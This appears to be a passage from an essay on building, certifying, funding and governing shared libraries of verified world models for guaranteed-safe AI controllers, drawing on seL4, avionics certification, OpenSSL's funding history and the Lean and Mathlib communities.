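In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the V&V 40 standard for medical devices. Analysts begin with the question they want to answer and the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role in answering it. They then judge the model's risk by how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more evidence they need that the software solves the equations correctly, that the model matches experiments, and that those experiments resemble the intended use. The following table applies this approach to the pump component.

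| Use of the pump component | Dependence on the model | Harm if it is wrong | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the electricity bill | High | A small overspend | The manufacturer's data sheet |
| Advising an operator who watches the level gauge | Moderate | Usually small, because the operator can step in | A month of flow logs from a similar site |
| Proving that an AI controller may run the pump alone | High | A town without water | Tests of the installed pump over its full range of pressures, separate from the data that set the range |

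The scheme also explains why guaranteed-safe AI would need such good models. When an AI system acts because a proof permits it, the proof is the only safeguard unless the operator adds another, so the decision depends almost entirely on the model. A valve that limits the outflow, like the one suggested earlier for the waterworks, reduces that dependence and therefore the evidence needed to qualify the demand model.

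The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a similar approach in its 2023 guidance on models in medical-device applications. The guidance separates evidence that a model fits the data used to calibrate it from evidence that it predicts other data, a distinction that users of nuclear data also need to make. In January 2025 the FDA proposed the same approach for AI models in applications for new drugs. Under it, the rabbit-heart model might be credible enough for screening compounds but not for replacing a safety trial.

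Learned models are harder to assess in this way. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the world models inside current AI systems predict well but usually come without stated assumptions, uncertainty bounds or operating limits. If the limits aren't stated, a regulator can't tell whether a new use exceeds them.

### A kernel with a proof and a list of assumptions

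The operating-system kernel seL4 comes with a proof and a public list of the proof's assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the seL4 Foundation, explains that the proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the compiled program. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, that the hardware works as modeled, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, so it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

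Most of these assumptions require work from the integrator. For example, a company that attaches a network card that can write directly to memory must verify the card's driver. It must also choose a configuration that the proof covers. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the verification still applies only to single-core systems. Companies have nevertheless put seL4 into commercial products, including electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO.

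Heiser wrote in March that the verification rules out kernel crashes if the proof's assumptions hold. In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical crash on some older ARM processors. A program with enough access rights could remove a page of memory from use and then ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on it. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still in use, so the processor raised an error and the whole system crashed. The bug was in every earlier version and also affected configurations with a completed proof, because the proof assumed that cache maintenance was correct.

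The developers had publicly listed this assumption, but until then nobody had found that it was false. An assumption list is most useful when people test what is on it. The developers did this for the next release, 17.0.0, by auditing the parts of verified configurations that lie outside the proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of the problems that the release fixed.

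### Whether regulators accept proofs

In aviation, a proof can replace some tests. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that since 2002 Airbus has used proofs in place of unit tests, which check one function at a time. Engineers specify in a formal language what each function must do, then use a qualified tool, Caveat, to prove that the code does it. These proofs don't show that functions work together, so Airbus still needed other checks for errors in how one function uses another.

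Other companies had trouble getting similar credit because DO-178B gave certifiers no clear criteria for judging a proof. The slide deck *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes one user's complaint that the process for getting a formal proof through certification "is not well documented". The resulting supplement, DO-333, requires a notation with a precise meaning, a sound method of analysis and a justification for every assumption.

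Most of this credit is for showing that software meets its requirements, but Airbus has also relied on a formal model of something physical. Its engineers use a tool called aiT to calculate an upper bound on a program's running time and show that it will always finish in time. The tool contains a model of the processor and its memory controller, and the bound is deliberately high. Airbus qualified aiT and uses it to meet certification objectives. The precedent is encouraging for world models, although a processor is much easier to model than the behavior of a town's customers.

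Other standards give proofs less credit. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for the two highest risk levels but doesn't require it, and the seL4 Foundation interprets the standard to mean that tests against a formal specification also count. Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, requires formal proof at its highest level, but only down to the design, and an informal argument can connect the design to the code.

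Europe's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, may give proofs more weight. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation proposed adding formal verification to the draft standard for operating systems as a way to establish correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The draft would otherwise have required the makers of a verified kernel to supply weaker evidence as well, such as the results of a program that searches code for memory errors. The drafters accepted the additions for all three properties, according to the abstracts of the foundation's September 2026 conference, but the standard was not yet final.

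A panel at the same conference discussed a deadlock in which regulators won't require formal verification until there are enough tools and trained people, and companies won't invest in these until regulators require it. An AI controller would be even harder to qualify, because the committee responsible for guidance on machine learning aboard aircraft had not finished writing it.

### A package for a world-model component

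A world-model library could combine these practices by adding a table of credit, like the one in the FAA's circular, to each component's record. For the waterworks, part of the table might read as follows.

| Claim | Credit | The library supplies | The operator must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety theorem follows from its assumptions | Full | The proof, its exact dependencies and a checker that can read them | Nothing more |
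| The pump delivers 5.7 to 6.3 m³/h | Partial | Test results for pumps of this type, with their ages and pressures | A flow test of the installed pump |
| The control program behaves like the verified controller | Partial | Source code, a proof and test cases | Tests on the installed computer and sensors |
| Customers draw at most 5 m³/h | None | A method for measuring peak demand | Local meter readings and an alarm for higher demand |
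| Power cuts last at most 4 hours, with at least 28.6 hours between them | None | The assumption in plain language | Outage records and a commitment from the power company |

The package should also list known faults, as the FAA requires. It must show the regulator that the proof applies to this particular waterworks. Ammann lists this among the unsolved problems of passing verified components between organizations, along with proving something to an outsider without revealing private information. The certificate could include the installed pump's serial number and a fingerprint of the control program, so that replacing either would invalidate the certificate. The operator's flow test would need a date and an expiry, because these identifiers would not show that the pump still delivers its listed flow.

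The first operator to use a component would have the hardest job, because under the FAA's approach the regulator would accept the component only as part of a working system. That operator would have to help write the table, agree with the library and the regulator on how to divide the work, and run tests that later users would benefit from.

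## Maintaining and paying for a shared library

Upkeep benefits other people, as the first operator's tests do, but the work continues for as long as anyone relies on the library. Somebody has to answer fault reports, retest pumps, repair proofs and send out advisories, and the users who benefit have little reason to pay.

### Why few users pay

A shared model is what economists call a public good. One town's use of a pump component leaves just as much of it for other towns, and an open license lets any town use it without paying. Suppose that keeping the component accurate costs $60,000 a year and saves each of 50 towns $3,000 a year. Together they save $150,000, so the maintenance is worth paying for, and an equal share would be $1,200. But any one town can keep using the component without paying, as long as enough others pay. If 30 towns stop paying, the other 20 have to pay $3,000 each,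 which is all they save. If one more stops, the rest lose money by continuing to pay.

The people who could maintain a shared library also have weak incentives to do it. Grants usually pay for projects with an end date, and upkeep has none. In mathematics, hiring committees have for decades judged candidates mainly by the theorems they prove, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). Someone who spends a year repairing other people's proofs has little to show such a committee.

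### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that websites, phones and many other devices use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a bug in it called Heartbleed. A missing length check let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and secret keys. The bug had been in released versions for about two years, although the code was public.

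Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wrote in a post quoted in *economics of free software* (2014) that the OpenSSL Software Foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also sold support and consulting, but he wrote that its gross revenue had never passed $1 million in a year. ACM Queue estimated that the donations would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

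ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* reports that OpenSSL had one full-time employee and that Marquess thought it needed half a dozen. At the $100 an hour implied by ACM Queue, six would cost about $1.2 million a year. In the first week or so after Heartbleed was disclosed, donors, mostly individuals, gave $9,000, enough for 90 hours of work at that rate. One person told Threatpost that most companies that relied on OpenSSL had no idea they used it. Marquess wrote in a post published by Zeus News that one developer could have earned far more from commercial work if he had been willing to neglect OpenSSL.

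After Heartbleed, large technology companies set up a fund through the Linux Foundation. It paid for a security audit and for two people to work on OpenSSL full time for three years, according to OpenSSL (2023). But when SecurityWeek later interviewed the developer Matt Caswell, nearly all the money that followed Heartbleed had run out, and he still described stable funding as a challenge.

Two independent organizations now manage OpenSSL together, as Ericson describes in *State of the OpenSSL community*. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) had 21 staff in 2025 and earned all its revenue from support contracts. It roughly broke even, and 86 percent of its customers renewed. The OpenSSL Foundation (2024) pays its staff partly with gifts from sponsors such as Bloomberg and Microsoft. It works on behalf of users who are unlikely to buy a contract, such as academics and independent developers.

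The first serious money therefore came only after a disaster, and replacing it with steady income took about a decade. Donations can work when a project organizes them early. Supporters of PHP, a programming language for websites, started a foundation in 2021, when one of the language's main developers was moving on to other work. The PHP Foundation (2026) reports that 536 sponsors and individual donors supported it in 2025, and that its 11 contracted developers helped it write about 42 percent of the changes to PHP's core that year.

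### What existing libraries live on

Lean began as a research project, but users expected a better product as their numbers grew. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes gifts that support Lean, including $5 million from Simons Foundation International to the Lean FRO. "Without this money, it would be impossible to run," says Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. The Lean FRO started as a nonprofit in July 2023 and is due to disband after five years and become a foundation like those behind Linux and the programming language Rust.

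In 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave another $5 million to the Lean FRO and $5 million to start the Mathlib Initiative, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. The Lean FRO's share pays for five engineers for three years (de Moura 2026, *The State of Lean*). That is about $330,000 per engineer per year, including whatever else the gift covers. Slides by Breitner list about 20 people at the Lean FRO. If they all cost as much, it needs nearly $7 million a year.

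The Lean FRO reports that in July 2026 it received the largest single donation in its history, from Amazon. De Moura also works for Amazon, so the future foundation will have to decide how much say its biggest donor gets.

Mathlib keeps funding and decision-making more separate. The Mathlib Initiative is a program of Renaissance Philanthropy, which handles payroll, hiring and legal questions. Massot (2025) wrote in *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* that this help is "100% required" because none of the volunteers could do the work or wanted to learn it. The Initiative's staff help with reviewing, but Mathlib's maintainers still make the decisions. In the same discussion, Chris Hughes worried that people would miss this distinction, since the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name. The Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* lists people at universities,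 Google DeepMind and the Initiative itself.

Tau Ceti, the library that AI systems write, has hardly any money of its own. Contributors pay for the AI that generates their code. The project covers initial tests and reviews for individual contributors, though its organizers say they don't really have a budget even for this. They built a system that reviews every request automatically but have switched it off, and contributors can run reviews on their own AI subscriptions instead.

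The organizers eventually want large contributors to support reviewing with money, computing or the use of their own models. The same pool would cover free reviews of small contributions. This is fair, since large contributors create most of the reviewing work. But the companies submitting the most code would then be helping to fund the review of their own code, so the organizers should choose the reviewing models themselves. The organizers also acknowledge that AI costs keep out people who can't pay, and they don't know what to do about it.

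| Library | Who pays | Size | Who decides | If the money ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Volunteers and their employers; $5 million from Gerko for the Initiative | 28 maintainers and 32 other reviewers | The maintainers | Volunteers carry on without paid reviewers |
| Lean FRO | Foundations, Gerko, Amazon and the AI company Harmonic | About 20 people | Its own leadership | Planned move to a foundation after five years |
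| Tau Ceti | Contributors, for their own AI | Hardly any central budget | People for the roadmaps, AI reviewers for the code | The code stays free, but updates may stop |
| BioModels | Mainly the European Molecular Biology Laboratory's member states, plus grants | About a week of work per curated model | The institute that hosts it | The files could stay online while checking slows |
| ENDF/B nuclear data | Mainly the US government | Staff at national laboratories | The working group CSEWG | Old files still work, but evaluators' skills are lost |
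| NEMO ocean model | Five research and forecasting bodies | At least five person-years a year | A steering committee of the partners | Other partners can continue if one leaves |

The entries in the last column are mostly informed guesses, because none of these libraries has yet lost all its funding.

Combining two of these figures gives a rough annual cost for maintaining a world-model library. If each of 1,000 components needs a week of expert attention every year, as a model does when it enters BioModels, the library needs about 22 people. At the Lean FRO's cost per person, that is about $7 million a year, so a gift the size of the one to the Mathlib Initiative would last roughly eight months. AI can lower the cost of repairing proofs, but engineers still have to inspect physical equipment such as pumps in person.

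### Two proposals from 2026

On October 22 and 23, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications. They recommended that subject experts guide the building and upkeep of reusable formal libraries. They also want hiring and promotion committees to credit maintenance of shared projects, along with formalization, exposition and new ways of using AI. The center acknowledges that many of the changes may temporarily add to faculty workloads.

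Credit is a cheap remedy and would help wherever university staff do the work. It would help less with a model of a waterworks, because the people who know pumps best work for utilities and manufacturers and need paid hours more than credit.

ARIA's problem is closer to that of a world-model library. In May, Ammann listed what somebody will have to provide for its open-source tools after the program ends in late 2027: maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after that, so most of the benefit would arrive when the current funding is gone. ARIA has about a year left to plan a successor, which the Lean FRO did years in advance.

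### Who should run it and who should pay

A single institution could set one format, keep one list of dependents and issue all advisories. It could also offer staff permanent jobs, as a host like BioModels' can. But one budget cut would hurt every component. In a federation, hydrologists could run the water models and epidemiologists the disease models, and the others would keep working if one member dropped out. But members would be slow to agree, and users might get conflicting warnings. For nuclear data, several laboratories do the evaluations and one body tests and releases the result. A world-model library could sensibly divide the work in a similar way, centralizing the format, release tests and advisories while leaving the models to specialists.

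Governments can pay for work that has no customers yet, and their support has sustained nuclear data work for more than half a century. Their priorities also shift, as ARIA's did when it dropped its second round of funding for physical systems. Philanthropists can move quickly, but the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO's newest team both started with gifts from the same man.

An industry levy solves the problem of the towns that stop paying, because nobody can opt out. The grid regulator NERC already gets most of its money from a levy on the companies that supply electricity to customers. The 50 waterworks could each pay their $1,200 with the annual license fee. But a levy needs a law, and the utilities that pay it may press the library to leave out a pump range that is inconvenient for them. It also can't fund subjects with no obvious industry to charge, such as human behavior. Support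 contracts don't need a law, but staff then work first on what paying customers want.

A levy looks best for infrastructure, where regulators already know every user. Governments would have to pay for the rest, with philanthropy funding the start.

### Who may overrule an expert

In *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, Hofer (2026) fears that agencies and companies will make the important decisions about AI in mathematics and bring in mathematicians only afterward, to check results and maintain infrastructure. The same could happen to engineers, so an official who has never seen the pump shouldn't be able to change its range to meet a deadline.

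But experts can all make the same mistake, as the Ariane engineers did when they left a variable unprotected. They may also have to judge their own earlier work. The best compromise is to let only specialists change a component's content, but let a safety officer from outside their group suspend it. Because a mistaken suspension could force operators to run their pumps by hand for a week, the officer should have to publish a reason and hear an appeal quickly.

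Engineers can estimate how often the tank will fall below 20 m³, but the town should decide how often is acceptable. Ammann's program includes research on how people affected by such choices could deliberate over them.

Specialists will also disagree. If the library keeps only one model of demand, operators have a simple choice and reviewers can concentrate on that model, but if specialists in the minority turn out to be right, they have to rebuild their model from scratch. Keeping competing models costs more, and an operator under pressure may pick whichever one lets the proof succeed. The nuclear data libraries of the United States, Europe and Japan coexist because different governments pay for them. A single library would have to reserve money for a second model where the evidence is weak, and require operators to declare which models they tried.

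### What to keep secret and who is liable

The waterworks' safety proof would be useful to an attacker. It shows that the level can be as low as 42.5 m³ when the power fails, and that a power cut of four and a half hours on a day of high demand would then bring it down to the minimum. The library can publish the equations, the general theorems and the test results for each type of pump, and the operator can give the site's thresholds and records only to the regulator.

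Keeping a component secret means fewer people can find its mistakes. But mistakes also went unnoticed in OpenSSL, whose code was public, because hardly anyone had the job of reading it. A confidential component with two paid reviewers may therefore be safer than a public one with none. Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs as a possible solution, since they let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For some biological models, such as one that predicts which changes make a virus spread faster, the equations themselves may be too dangerous to publish.

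If a faulty pump range in the library leaves 50 towns without water, somebody has to bear the loss. The Apache license, which Tau Ceti uses, disclaims liability as far as the law allows. Making the operator liable is reasonable because only the operator can test the installed pump, and volunteers might not contribute if they could be sued. But a small town can't audit thousands of lines of definitions, and maintainers who are never liable for their errors have less reason to look for them.

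European law tends to place liability for defects on whoever sells the product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product but exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds an exempt component into a commercial controller can still be liable for defects in that component. A library that charged for its components could lose the exemption, which is a reason to fund it through a levy instead of sales.

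Insurance is difficult because an error in a shared component affects every town at once. If a failure costs each of the 50 towns $2 million, the insurer needs $100 million in reserve, far more than the library's yearly budget. The library could reasonably accept liability for its own conduct, such as failing to disclose a known fault, and leave the operator responsible for the installed system.

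### Signs that a library is failing

When a library lacks reviewers, the easiest sign to measure is a growing review queue. If 40 contributions arrive each week and reviewers finish 35, the backlog grows by 260 a year. When the Mathlib Initiative planned its first year, about 300 requests were waiting, with a median wait of around two weeks. It aimed to answer 90 percent of review rounds within a week by September 2026, and planned to close abandoned requests automatically. Closing them is sensible, but it shortens the queue without any reviewing, so the time to a first answer is a better measure than the queue's length.

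Areas with a single maintainer are harder to notice, because everything works until that person leaves. Suppose a library has 20 areas and each maintainer has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year. With one maintainer per area, an average of two areas a year lose their only maintainer. With two per area who leave independently, the library has an area lose both in the same year about once every five years. Counting the people who approved a change in each area over the past year would show which areas depend on one person better than a list of maintainers would.

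Maintainers should also record how long a finished fix waits before users can install it. The wait was less than a day for Lean's July kernel bug and about six weeks for Fedora's Rocq packages.

Users who stop trusting a library make their own copies. After the Heartbleed bug, the developers of the operating system OpenBSD started their own version of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL, and Google started another, BoringSSL. Both groups had the resources to maintain a copy. A waterworks that corrects its own copy of the pump file without telling the maintainers probably doesn't, and its correction never reaches the other 49 towns. If certificates have to be checked against the library regularly, each check can include a fingerprint of the component in use. Maintainers could then tell that users are leaving if a growing share of fingerprints match no published version.
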